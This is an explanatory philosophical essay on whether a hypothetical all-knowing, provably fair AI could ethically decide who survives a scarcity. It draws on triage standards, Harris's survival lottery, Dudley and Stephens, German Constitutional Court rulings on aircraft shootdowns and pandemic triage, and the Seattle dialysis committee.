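# Could a Provably Fair AI Ethically Decide Who Lives and Who Dies, and Why Do People Object?

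## The thought experiment and the argument behind it

Deciding who lives and who dies when not everyone can be saved is an old problem in moral philosophy, medicine and law. Doctors face it when a hospital has fewer ventilators than patients who need one, and judges have faced it when shipwrecked sailors killed one of their number to feed the rest. The people who decide usually have little time, know little about those whose lives are at stake, and may have favourites. A thought experiment removes these defects by replacing the human decider with a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task and can prove its decision fair. Could such a system ethically make the decision, and why do people object to the idea?

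### The case

In the thought experiment ("the case" for short), a threat endangers the lives of *n* people, and there are means to save only *k* of them. An AI system has better information about each person than that person has, including their medical condition, how they would respond to treatment, their habits and attachments, what they would do with further years, and what they would want if they thought about it clearly. It uses this information to rank everyone from first to last. The first *k* live and the other *n* − *k* die. The system also supplies a proof that the ranking is fair, which a patient reader or an independent checking program could follow step by step.

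The case leaves open who built the system, who asked it for a ranking, whether the people ranked agreed to this, and what raises a person's rank. It also leaves open how the people at the bottom die, which matters a great deal.

The case has no known published original, so its terms have to be stipulated. Its nearest relative may be Neal Shusterman's series of young adult novels, *Arc of a Scythe*, except that the case assigns the killing to an AI instead of to humans. The Christian Science Monitor's *Neal Shusterman blurs the line between ‘real’ and digital life* describes a benevolent AI called the Thunderhead that controls almost everything and has eliminated disease, war and death itself, while human officials called scythes kill a number of people each year to hold the population down. The scythes are the one institution outside the Thunderhead's authority. Kirkus Reviews describes the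 Thunderhead as almost omniscient, so it has nearly the knowledge that the case requires. Humans do the killing anyway, and some of them prefer massacre and want to abolish the rules against bias.

### Rescue and killing

Two very different practices fit the description so far. In *selection for rescue*, someone chooses who gets a scarce means of survival, and the others die of what already threatens them. For example, a doctor may have only one ventilator for several patients in respiratory failure. In *selection for death*, someone chooses people who would otherwise have lived and kills them to save others, as when a surgeon kills a healthy visitor and gives the organs to patients who need them.

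The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compared two cases in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the first, a doctor has enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people think the doctor should save the five. In the second, the doctor can save several dangerously ill people only by killing a particular person and making a serum from the body. Most people think the doctor must not do this, even though in both cases one person dies and more live. Foot explains the difference by distinguishing withholding aid from inflicting injury. The philosopher John Harris's survival lottery would make selection for death a public policy, under which healthy people would be killed at random to supply organs to others.

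Courts have also considered selection for death, most famously in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, which the England and Wales High Court decided in December 1884. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, adrift in an open boat, had killed Richard Parker, a boy much weaker than they were, and fed on his body. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not done this, and that the boy would probably have died before them. The court held that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He also asked whether the value of lives was to be measured by strength, intellect or something else, and objected that the sailors' principle left the decision to the person who stood to benefit from it.

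The thought experiment reads almost like a reply to Coleridge. The machine is the judge, its rule is the measure, and it gains nothing from anyone's death unless someone adds that detail. But Coleridge denied that a man may kill an innocent and unoffending neighbour to save his own life, so the sailors' crime was not that they had measured badly. It is hard to see how a better judge with a better measure would have changed that verdict.

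Some real decisions share features of both practices. *Ex-post* triage, which *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* distinguishes from *ex-ante* triage, means stopping one patient's intensive care in favour of a new arrival. The first patient then dies of the illness, as in selection for rescue, but only after somebody has withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive.

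### Triage, standards and lotteries

Triage is the established practice closest to the case. It began on battlefields, where preserving manpower took priority over the health of wounded soldiers. In a statement on public health emergencies, the World Medical Association (WMA, 2023) defines triage as sorting or prioritising people by their health needs and how likely they are to respond to treatment. The WMA adds that in extreme conditions, triage can mean leaving some people untreated when others are more likely to benefit or when more people can live as a result.

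An army that wants its soldiers back in combat and a hospital that wants to save the most patients may rank the same wounded people differently because they apply different *standards*. A standard is a rule for what a ranking should reward, such as chance of survival or life-years, the further years a person can expect to live if saved. Suppose a woman of 75 has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with treatment and could then expect ten more years, while a man of 20 has a 60 per cent chance and could expect sixty. She ranks first by chance of survival, but he ranks first by expected life-years, with 0.6 × 60 = 36 against her 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both calculations are correct, and learning more about the patients would not settle which standard should be used.

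The WMA also requires that triage rest principally on factors that the medical community determines and that bear directly on a person's health. Under such a rule, the system in the case could not use most of its information about people, including their characters, attachments and plans. Its information is an advantage only as far as the triage standard calls for it.

A *specification* is the standard written precisely enough for a machine to follow it and for a proof to refer to it. The two can differ widely, as they do in New York State's ventilator guidelines, which *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* examines. The standard is roughly likelihood of survival. The specification consists of SOFA scores (which rate how badly a patient's organs are failing), colour codes, and a timetable. A patient who keeps the ventilator after the 120-hour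 assessment is reassessed every 48 hours and keeps it only while showing signs of improvement. Someone could fully accept the standard and still doubt that a SOFA score is a good measure of likelihood of survival.

A *lottery* is selection by chance, with equal or weighted odds. Health systems have seldom used one, but *Lottery or Triage?* gives the example of Oregon, which allocated access to Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, by lot. The idea became more prominent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a much-cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. New York's guidelines also call for a lottery when clinical evidence can no longer separate the candidates. A guide for neurosurgeons, *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, adds that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance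 and requires little time or knowledge of the patients' histories, though it fails to maximise benefit when prognoses differ widely.

Much of this support for lotteries depends on not knowing how patients differ. Doctors draw lots when they cannot tell patients apart, but the system in the thought experiment can nearly always find a difference, even if it is only a week of expected life. It would still have reason to use a lottery only if the standard treated such differences as too small to count, or if people had a claim to equal chances regardless of what anyone knew about them.

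### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the reasoning in favour of the system comes out as follows.

1. *A choice is forced.* Not everyone can live, and someone or something must settle who does. A way of saving everyone would make this false, and so would an acceptable way of declining to choose.
2. *A fair standard exists* for ranking people for survival. This is false if every possible rule for ranking lives wrongs some of the people in the ranking.
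3. *The system knows the facts* that the standard calls for. It fails if the standard depends on something that nobody could know in advance, such as a decision the person has yet to make.
4. *It is possible to prove that the system applies the standard to the facts.* If no specification captures the standard, a proof about the specification proves something else.
5. *A choice that meets these conditions is ethical, whoever makes it.* This is false if the decider also needs something that fairness and knowledge do not supply, such as authority over the people concerned.

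*Conclusion:* the system's choice of who lives and who dies is ethical.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The thought experiment can simply stipulate some premises, such as that there are too few places. Coleridge pointed out that a ship might have picked the sailors up the next day, or that none might ever have come, and that killing the boy would have been pointless either way. An all-knowing system would have known which. We can also stipulate that the system has its facts right and its proof in order, and then examine whether that assumption makes sense. But the second and fifth premises are moral claims, and stipulating that the standard is fair does not show that a fair standard exists. The system could prove that the woman of 75 ranks first by chance of survival and that the man of 20 ranks first by life-years, but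 neither proof would show which standard is fair.

### What "fair" and "ethical" can mean

Part of the argument's appeal comes from words that change meaning between premises. "Fair" may describe the standard, meaning that the ranking rewards the right things; the procedure, meaning that the same rule applies to everyone and nobody manipulates the result; or the outcome, meaning the pattern of who lives and who dies. New York's guidelines rejected first come, first served as a tie-breaker because it penalises disadvantaged people, who might have poorer access to care. Even if a hospital applies that rule consistently, the survivors will tend to be the more advantaged patients. Ranking patients by chance of survival could have a similar effect where poverty has already damaged people's health. The proof in the fourth premise concerns the procedure, so it does not guarantee a fair pattern of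 deaths unless the standard already takes that pattern into account.

"Ethical" is also ambiguous. It may mean *permissible*, that whoever made the choice did nothing wrong; *the best available*, that no alternative was better; or *legitimate*, that the decider had the right to decide. A surgeon who kills one visitor to save five patients may bring about the best available result, counted in lives, by an act that most people regard as forbidden. If a stranger breaks into a hospital at night and reassigns its ventilators exactly as the triage committee would have done in the morning, no patient gets less than the standard allows, but the stranger had no right to decide.

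Philosophers disagree about whether a just result can make up for a defect of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the positions as they apply to states. John Rawls holds that just political institutions are necessarily legitimate, although legitimate ones may be unjust. Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just social order in an inappropriate way. Joseph Raz's view supports the fifth premise most. He holds that an authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to work those reasons out alone. An all-knowing system seems likely to pass that test, although Raz's view also limits what even a legitimate authority may order.

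The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from a more suspicious view of power in *Lecture I* (2024), which is about governing what he calls the Algorithmic City. He argues that any power of some people over others is presumptively in tension with individual liberty, with people's standing as equals, and with their collective control over the terms of their shared life. In his view, an AI system exercises power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects in ways that its makers and operators cannot foresee and control. The system in the thought experiment closely fits that description, because anyone who could foresee its ranking would not need it. Lazar therefore thinks such power needs to be justified, and the fifth premise is in effect that a fair standard and a sound proof are enough to justify it.

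### Whether it is ethical, and why people object

Whether an AI could ethically decide who lives and who dies is a separate question from why people object. Political theorists make the same distinction about legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe it is. In the normative sense, it has to meet some benchmark of justification, whatever they believe. A population might accept a system that ranked lives by a vile standard, or refuse one that met every condition in the argument. Experiments in which people rate a decision as less acceptable because a machine makes it are evidence about what people believe and accept, but they do not by themselves show that the decision is wrong.

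The two questions are not completely separate, though. People may object because they are unfamiliar with machines, or because they have noticed that one of the premises is false, even if they can't put it in these terms. Some political theorists would tie the questions more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Beetham holds that power is legitimate because it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. This is different from asking whether they approve. Voters could reject a system that passes Beetham's test because its ranking follows from convictions they hold. A system with a flawless proof could still fail the test if the proof started from a standard that none of them shared.

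## Choosing whom to save and choosing whom to kill

The first premise, that a choice is forced, is true of a hospital with one ventilator and three patients who will die without it. The staff may rank the patients, draw lots or treat whoever arrived first, and each of these methods decides who lives. They could also leave the ventilator off, but then all three would die and nobody would benefit.

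The premise is harder to defend when the choice is whom to kill. If two patients are dying of organ failure and a healthy person whose organs could save them is in the waiting room, the doctors can leave that person alone, although the two patients will then die. Harris uses his survival lottery to argue that leaving the healthy person alone is also a choice about who dies, and perhaps the wrong one.

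### The survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Patient Y needs a heart, patient Z needs lungs, and the hospital has no spare organs. Most people would say the doctors cannot save them. Y and Z reply that the doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person, A, and giving A's heart to Y and A's lungs to Z. They agree that killing the innocent is wrong. But they are innocent too, so they think sparing A amounts to preferring the lucky to the unlucky.

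Y and Z think that letting doctors seize passers-by would terrify everyone and give doctors far too much power, so they propose giving everyone a number. When doctors have two or more dying patients whom transplants could save, and natural deaths have supplied no suitable organs, they ask a central computer for a donor. The computer picks a suitable person at random, and the doctors kill that person and use the organs. People who brought their illness on themselves, such as heavy smokers with lung cancer, are not eligible for the organs.

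Singer (1977) estimates in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* that one donor could save four or five people. Suppose that in a population of one million, 400 people a year die for lack of an organ, and each donor could save four of them. The lottery would kill 100 people to save those 400, so the yearly risk of dying from either cause would fall from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 for a person of average health. This is why Harris thinks the scheme might improve everyone's chance of reaching old age.

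The doctors could answer that a person is responsible for a death only if they ought to have prevented it, and that doctors ought never to kill an innocent person. Y and Z accept the first part. But the second part assumes what the doctors need to prove, since the dispute is about whether they ought to kill one person to save two. Harris replies similarly to the complaint that the lottery means playing God, arguing that if people can change who dies, leaving things as they are also determines who dies. If he is right, the first premise holds for choosing whom to kill as well as for choosing whom to save.

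### Whether killing A is worse than letting Y and Z die

Foot's distinction between withholding aid and inflicting injury describes how the two outcomes differ, but Harris asks why the difference should matter so much. One answer, which Harris (1978) quotes from the philosopher J. G. Hanink, is that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intending A's death, while a physician can fail to save Y and Z without intending theirs. Harris had anticipated this in the original article, where he wrote that Y and Z want only the organs and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. His reply is hard to accept, since a robber who cut out a man's heart to sell it could equally claim that he did not intend the death.

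Even if the reply succeeds, the plan still uses A. Y and Z need A's body, whereas A would be just as well off if they had never existed. This objection to using people also fits a common reaction to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would divert it, and one explanation is that the single person's presence does nothing to help save the five. Harris considers a related objection, that the lottery treats people as interchangeable units, and has Y and Z ask why A's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. But the objection doesn't depend on A mattering more, because Y could have made the same complaint if the computer had drawn Y while Y was still healthy.

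A can also reply that people have a right to their own bodies. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body to stay alive. If so, Y and Z can have the same right to life as A and still have no claim to A's heart. Harris doesn't reply to this directly. He comes closest when discussing self-defence, which he calls the most promising objection to the scheme. The objection is that if I may kill A to save Y and Z, then A may kill me to save two others. Y and Z respond that they have a right of self-defence too, and that anyone who lives on after Y and Z have been left to die does so over their dead bodies. But self-defence normally permits force against someone who poses a threat, and A poses none.

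Harris also considers why healthy people should be in the draw. Y has sound lungs and Z has a sound heart, so doctors could kill Y and give the lungs to Z. A and Z would then be alive, whereas killing A would leave Y and Z alive. Two people survive either way, so the aim of saving the most lives does not explain why A should run any risk. Harris acknowledges that his argument changes here. Y and Z now say that drawing only from the sick would treat them as a class whose lives are worth less. They also deny that they are going to die anyway, because under the full lottery they would have the same chance as everyone else. The scheme therefore relies on a second moral claim, that the healthy must share the bad luck of the sick even when this saves no more lives. Someone could want to save as many people as possible and still reject that claim.

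Harris concedes that perhaps the only way to answer Y and Z is to trust the intuition that there is something wrong with the lottery. He wonders whether people would still trust that intuition if they lived in a society where the lottery worked and everyone accepted it. They might not, but people have grown used to practices that were wrong, so their loss of trust would not show that the intuition had been mistaken.

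### What an all-knowing machine would change

Another objection is that people might live in fear that the next letter would summon them to their deaths. Harris answers that the risk could be lower than that of dying on the roads, which few people worry about. He admits that seizing unwilling donors would be distressing, but argues that the deaths the lottery prevents would cause more distress. He is more concerned that judging who had caused their own illness would be agonisingly difficult, and that an unscrupulous programmer could misuse the computer.

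Singer mostly agrees with Harris about killing and letting die, but thinks the lottery fails because it weakens the incentive to stay healthy. A member who likes rich food can overeat and get a new heart from somebody healthier. Eating healthily does not reduce a member's chance of being drawn as a donor, and may increase it, because damaged organs are of little use to others. Excluding people who contributed to their own illness would restore the incentive to be careful, but Singer thinks this is unworkable because smoking, drinking, sugar, careless driving, stressful jobs and dangerous sports can all contribute. The scheme would have to let the imprudent benefit at the expense of the prudent, or regulate almost every part of its members' lives. Singer concludes that it cannot be justified even on utilitarian grounds, that is, by its overall consequences.

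An all-knowing system would remove much of this difficulty. *Choice, Chance and Control*, a critique of Harris, also imagines a lottery computer with detailed personal data. The system in the case could work out how far each habit had contributed to each failing organ and give careless people a higher chance of being drawn. Its proof could rule out tampering. But the facts alone wouldn't settle how much a person must have contributed to their illness before losing the right to a transplant, so someone would still have to set that standard.

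But the same knowledge weakens the case for joining. In the example above, the lottery reduces the average person's yearly risk to 1 in 10,000. Someone whose own risk of dying from organ failure was only 1 in 100,000 would become ten times as likely to die. People who don't know their prospects may think the lottery a good bet, but the system can identify who will need an organ and who never will. Singer suggested that the lottery could be voluntary, like a mutual benefit society whose members join with full knowledge of the terms. If applicants learned their prospects from the system, self-interested people who would never need an organ would stay out. The remaining members would be future patients, so the voluntary scheme would end up close to the one that Harris thought discriminated against the sick.

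None of this gives A a reason to accept being killed. Harris's draw is already procedurally fair because it gives suitable donors equal odds and leaves no room for favourites. Replacing it with a perfect ranking and a proof would better answer "Why me and not someone else?" But A can also ask why the doctors may kill anyone, and a fair method of selection doesn't answer that, just as drawing lots to choose a house doesn't give burglars the right to rob it.

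A patient who misses out on a scarce drug has weaker grounds to object than someone chosen to be killed. The drug was never theirs, other people need it just as badly, and giving it to someone else doesn't use the patient's body or put them in any new danger. Their main complaint would have to be that the hospital chose unfairly, which a fair ranking could answer. They might also object that the hospital should have bought more of the drug, or that whoever made the ranking had no authority to do so. But they couldn't object that nobody should have been selected, as someone chosen to be killed could.

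### Taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another

*Ex-post* triage, in which doctors stop one patient's treatment to save another, is harder to classify. Suppose a man has been on a ventilator for six days and has a 20 per cent chance of survival with it and none without it. A woman then arrives who has an 80 per cent chance with the ventilator and none without it. Giving it to her would raise the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.8. If the two had arrived together, most doctors who cared about saving lives would have given her the ventilator, but now they can do so only by disconnecting him.

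The doctor has to act before the man's illness kills him, but the woman needs the machine, not his body. She would have done at least as well if he had never been admitted. So the objection to using people, which is powerful against the survival lottery, doesn't apply here.

The man may still have a claim to keep treatment the hospital has already given him. Its strength could depend on the terms on which he received the treatment. Under New York's guidelines, patients keep their ventilators after a set time only while they are improving, so moving the machine is a bit like declining to renew a loan. An implanted pacemaker is harder to think of as a loan, and a transplanted heart is harder still, even though the hospital supplied these too.

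A rule against moving ventilators would spare patients the fear of losing theirs to a new arrival with a better prognosis. But time of arrival could then decide who lives, as it does under first come, first served. A system with perfect foresight could avoid moving the ventilator by refusing the man on Monday and keeping the machine for the woman who would arrive on Saturday. He would still die and she would still live, but nobody would have to disconnect him. Those who think disconnecting him is much worse would have to explain why reserving the machine is better for him, when it gives him less treatment and no chance of survival.

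### How German law has drawn the line

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled both on choosing whom to kill and on choosing whom to save. The first ruling concerned section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, passed in January 2005 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The section allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else could avert the danger. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Court declared the provision void for two reasons. First, the federation lacked the power to pass it, because the constitution did not allow the federation to use military weapons in response to a grave accident. Second, so far as the provision covered innocent people on board, it violated their right to life in conjunction with the guarantee of human dignity. The Court held that the state would be treating them as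 mere objects, "killed as a means to save others".

Y and Z need A's organs, but shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if it were empty. The passengers are therefore not a means in quite the way that A is, and the Court's objection is broader than the objection to using someone's body. It covers a law that authorises the state to deliberately kill people who are not responsible for a danger in order to protect others from it.

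The Court held that life and dignity receive the same protection however long a person has left to live, so the government's side could not rely on the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway. The Court also thought that officials on the ground would rarely know enough about what was happening on board, and a pilots' association told it that judgments about the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculative. The Court treated this uncertainty as an additional reason for its decision. An all-knowing system would remove the uncertainty, but the argument about equal protection would still apply, even to passengers who were certain to die within ten minutes.

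The Court also called it a preposterous fiction to suppose that people who board a plane consent to being shot down. Singer's volunteers, by contrast, would actually have consented. In principle, the Court accepted shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, since they created the danger and could end it by giving up their plan. It struck down that part of the provision too, but only because the federation lacked the power to enact it.

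The second ruling came during the COVID-19 pandemic, after people with disabilities complained that the law did not protect them if intensive care ran short. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court found that the legislature had breached the constitution by failing to act. Citing its 2006 judgment, the Court repeated that human dignity forbids "any weighing of life against life", but said this does not prevent the legislature from setting criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

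One permissible criterion is the patient's chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. In the Court's view, this concerns only the prospects of treatment and involves no judgement about the value of the patient's life. Using long-term survival instead would aim to maximise lifespans, and would regularly disadvantage people with disabilities who had, or whom doctors assumed to have, a shorter life expectancy. The Court left the legislature to choose between substantive criteria, procedural safeguards such as requiring several people to decide, and other measures.

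Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) describes its requirements. The section applied only when a communicable disease was at least partly responsible for the shortage. Doctors had to decide by current and short-term probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also prohibited *ex-post* triage, so in the example above the man would have kept his ventilator even though the only criterion the law allowed favoured the woman.

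Doctors challenged the law, and the Court struck it down in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), a notice in the federal law gazette, declares section 5c void because it is incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects occupational freedom. According to the Library of Congress, the Court found that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to choose and carry out treatment. Such interference requires a valid statute, and the federation had no power to pass this one. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, explains that the rule dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight one. The Court rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. Two of the eight judges dissented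 from the decision to strike the law down.

Because the lack of federal power was enough to decide the case, the Court did not consider whether the rules were otherwise constitutional. It struck down the ban on moving a ventilator along with the rest of section 5c, without finding that such a ban is wrong or that moving a ventilator is acceptable. The doctors' chamber in Bremen welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), while the federal and state disability commissioners, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), called on the states to agree on uniform protections immediately. The duty to protect people with disabilities, which the Court established in 2021, still applies. The states may pass rules like those in section 5c if they respect it, and they will have to decide whether to include the ban on taking treatment away.

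## What would make a ranking of lives fair

The German parliament's vote made short-term survival the legal standard for pandemic triage for almost three years, but did not make it fair. The argument's second premise is that a fair standard for ranking people exists. People have proposed several standards, with a good argument for each, but the standards rank the same patients differently.

### One ventilator and three patients

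Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and three patients who will all die without it. Ana is 25. With the ventilator, she has a 40 per cent chance of survival, and if she survives she can expect to live another 50 years. Ben is 60 and has an 80 per cent chance of survival, with another 15 years expected if he survives. Carla is 40 and has a 60 per cent chance, with another 30 years expected. Carla has three dependants, while Ana and Ben have none.

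| Standard | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Ben |
| Expected life-years | 20 | 12 | 18 | Ana |
| Fewest years lived | 25 | 60 | 40 | Ana |
| Dependants | 0 | 0 | 3 | Carla |
| Equal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | Whoever wins |
| Lottery weighted by chance of survival | 22% | 44% | 33% | Whoever wins |

Ana's expected life-years, for example, are 0.4 × 50 = 20. In the weighted lottery, each patient's odds are their chance divided by 1.8, the sum of all three chances.

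### Saving the most lives

The simplest standard is to save as many people as possible. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight principles for allocating scarce resources such as organs and vaccines, and concludes that this one seems to need no special justification. Every life is valuable, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. When there is only one ventilator, the standard means giving it to the patient with the best chance of survival. A hospital that faced the same choice a hundred times would save about 80 people by always choosing the patient in Ben's position, about 60 by drawing lots, and about 40 by always choosing the patient in Ana's.

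Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that numbers matter in themselves. He returns to Foot's scarce drug, which can save either one person or five others, and first supposes that the one person, David, owns it. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug, since none of the five has a claim to it. If David may put his own life first, Taurek sees no reason why another owner of the drug would be wrong to give it to David. In that case nobody has a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them.

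Taurek also questions whether five deaths are worse than one. He imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose his life, but none of them would lose more because the other four died too. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would save five of them rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He does not think of people in that way, because he is concerned with the loss to each person. If he had no special tie to any of the six people, he would toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of being saved. This reduces the expected number of survivors from five to three. He would still toss the coin if there were fifty people on one side.

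In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David may save himself, but that this permission does not extend to a bystander who would lose nothing by saving the five. By Taurek's reasoning, a bystander could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, because the first stranger could have put his own arm first. Taurek accepts this, but few other people would. On adding up losses, Parfit points out that a person who has fifty headaches suffers more than a person who has one, even though the fifty never hurt all at once. Fifty people who have one headache each suffer about as much in total as the person who has fifty, although nobody feels all of it.

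Parfit argues convincingly that five deaths are worse than one, but David could agree and still feel that he deserved some chance of being saved. Ana has a similar complaint about a hospital that always picks the patients with the best prognosis, because it will never pick her, even though it may save more people.

### Years to come and years already lived

The argument for maximising life-years is that every rescue only extends a life, and a longer extension seems better than a shorter one. This aim can conflict sharply with saving the most lives. Persad and colleagues compare saving one person of 20 who would live another 60 years with saving three people of 70 who would each live another 10. Saving the 20-year-old gains twice as many life-years but saves a third as many people.

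The main objection to maximising total life-years is that the total doesn't depend on who gets them. This standard would give an extra year to an eighty-year-old rather than a slightly shorter extension to a twenty-year-old. It also disadvantages people whose disability or illness shortens their lives, as Germany's Constitutional Court pointed out.

The health economist Alan Williams looked instead at how much life people have already had. His view is called the fair innings argument, after a batsman's turn in cricket. Persad and colleagues describe it as allocating treatment by how far short of a normal lifespan each person would fall without help. If a normal lifespan is 80 years, Ana would fall 55 years short, Carla 40 and Ben 20. This is the same order that life-years give, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a woman of 25 has a disease that will kill her at 30 even if she gets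 the ventilator, and a man of 60 could live to 75. If they are equally likely to survive, the man comes first by life-years, but the woman comes first under fair innings.

Strict priority to the youngest would put a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old woman. Persad and colleagues think this is wrong because the woman has a more developed personality and has begun projects she has not finished. The rule also ignores prognosis, so Ana would still come first even if her chance of survival were 1 per cent.

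Ben might call the rule ageist. Persad and colleagues answer that age differs from sex or race because everyone who is 65 was once 25. This answer works best for a rule that has always been in force. If the hospital adopts the rule today, it will disadvantage Ben at 60, though it never protected him at 25. But fair innings relies on the fact that he has had 35 more years of life than Ana, which is true whatever the rules were at the time.

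### The sickest and the first to arrive

Emergency departments commonly treat the sickest patients first. This makes sense when the shortage is temporary, because the staff can save the patient who is about to die and then treat the others. When the shortage is permanent, saving one patient always means losing another. Persad and colleagues give the example of a scarce liver going to an acutely ill patient, while a healthier patient with progressive liver disease goes without and may later be worse off. They call the sickest-first principle inherently flawed because how sick someone is today is morally arbitrary.

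Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives a reason to take the rule of treating the sickest first more seriously. Transplant systems often give priority to sicker patients, even though operating earlier on less sick ones might produce better results overall. Passing over the sickest would leave people feeling that society could abandon them. That harm matters, but it doesn't help decide who gets the ventilator, since Ana, Ben and Carla will all die without it. If Ana would die tonight and the others on Thursday, the rule would favour her only because she would die sooner, although she is the least likely to survive.

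New York rejected first come, first served as a tie-breaker. The American Thoracic Society has defended it as "a natural lottery", and it spares doctors from moving a ventilator from one patient to another. But Persad and colleagues point out that wealthier people hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. A hospital that wants to choose patients by chance can draw lots instead.

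### Social worth and the Seattle committee

None of these standards accounts for Carla's dependants. If she dies, three other people will suffer a serious loss, and it may seem callous to ignore them in a fair ranking. A similar argument applies to scientists close to a cure and anyone else whose survival would do a lot of good. A committee in Seattle tried to rank people partly on this basis in the early 1960s.

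Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist, had invented a U-shaped tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. Permanent kidney failure had always been fatal, but now some patients could live with it for years. According to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010), the dialysis centre that opened in January 1962 had three machines and could treat about nine patients. The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous people to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

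Alexander (1962), reporting for *Life* magazine, describes how the committee chose among candidates. Doctors removed the medically unsuitable candidates and advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45. The committee then decided to consider only residents of Washington State, because their taxes had helped pay for the research. These rules improved each remaining candidate's odds from about one in 50 to about one in four. For the final choice, the members agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential.

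Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates: a chemist, an accountant, a housewife, an aircraft worker with six children, and a small businessman with three. The housewife on the committee said that the chemist and the accountant were the best educated, if the members wanted the highest potential for service to society. The banker, in Sanford's account, replied that these two had provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden anyone else. The state official objected that this would penalise people for having provided for their families. The surgeon thought the businessman's church work showed character that would help him through the treatment, and the lawyer remarked that it would also help him endure a lingering death. The labour leader thought that a widow with three children would find a new husband more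 easily than one with six. The committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

In 1967 two legal scholars, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, accused the committee of judging people by middle-class suburban values. "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys," they wrote, in a line Sanford quotes. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* adds that being unmarried or a person of colour also counted against a candidate. Alexander joked that anyone planning to come before the committee should have many children, throw away all their money, and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

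The state official thought the main problem was a lack of information, and the members agreed to hire a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist. The system in the thought experiment would do this job perfectly, and could have told the committee whether a widow would remarry or a patient would keep to his diet. But the members also disagreed about whether to save the people who would contribute most or those whose deaths would leave the greatest burden, and an investigator couldn't settle that. The lawyer believed that a person's contribution to society should decide the matter, but he wasn't sure that he would rank a great symphony above the needs of a woman with six children.

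A narrower version of the standard is easier to defend. If Carla were the only person who could keep the hospital's other ventilators running, saving her would save other patients too. Persad and colleagues accept this kind of priority in some public health emergencies because it helps other people survive and does not treat essential workers as worth more in themselves. Carla's dependants would grieve and might become poor, but they would not die for lack of a ventilator, so having dependants does not give her priority under this argument.

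The shortage in Seattle was also less inevitable than it looked. The committee had to choose between patients only because nobody had yet paid for more machines. Treatment cost about $15,000 a year per patient, and the banker observed that Congress could take care of everyone if it provided the money. In 1972 Congress made patients with kidney failure eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, which removed the need for the committee.

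### Lotteries and the strength of claims

At their first meeting, the members of the Seattle committee seriously considered drawing straws, and the surgeon was almost ready to vote for it. An equal lottery would have given the chemist and the aircraft worker the same chance without anyone comparing their value, and going to church would not have improved a patient's odds. Persad and colleagues accept these advantages but think a lottery leaves out too much. Used alone, it would give the same odds to someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months.

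The philosopher John Broome has tried to explain why lotteries seem fair, in a theory that Piller sets out in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them, and not just because it would do some good. On his theory, fairness requires that claims "should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, giving it to either of them leaves the claims unequally satisfied. A lottery is fairer because it treats them equally in one respect, their chance of getting it.

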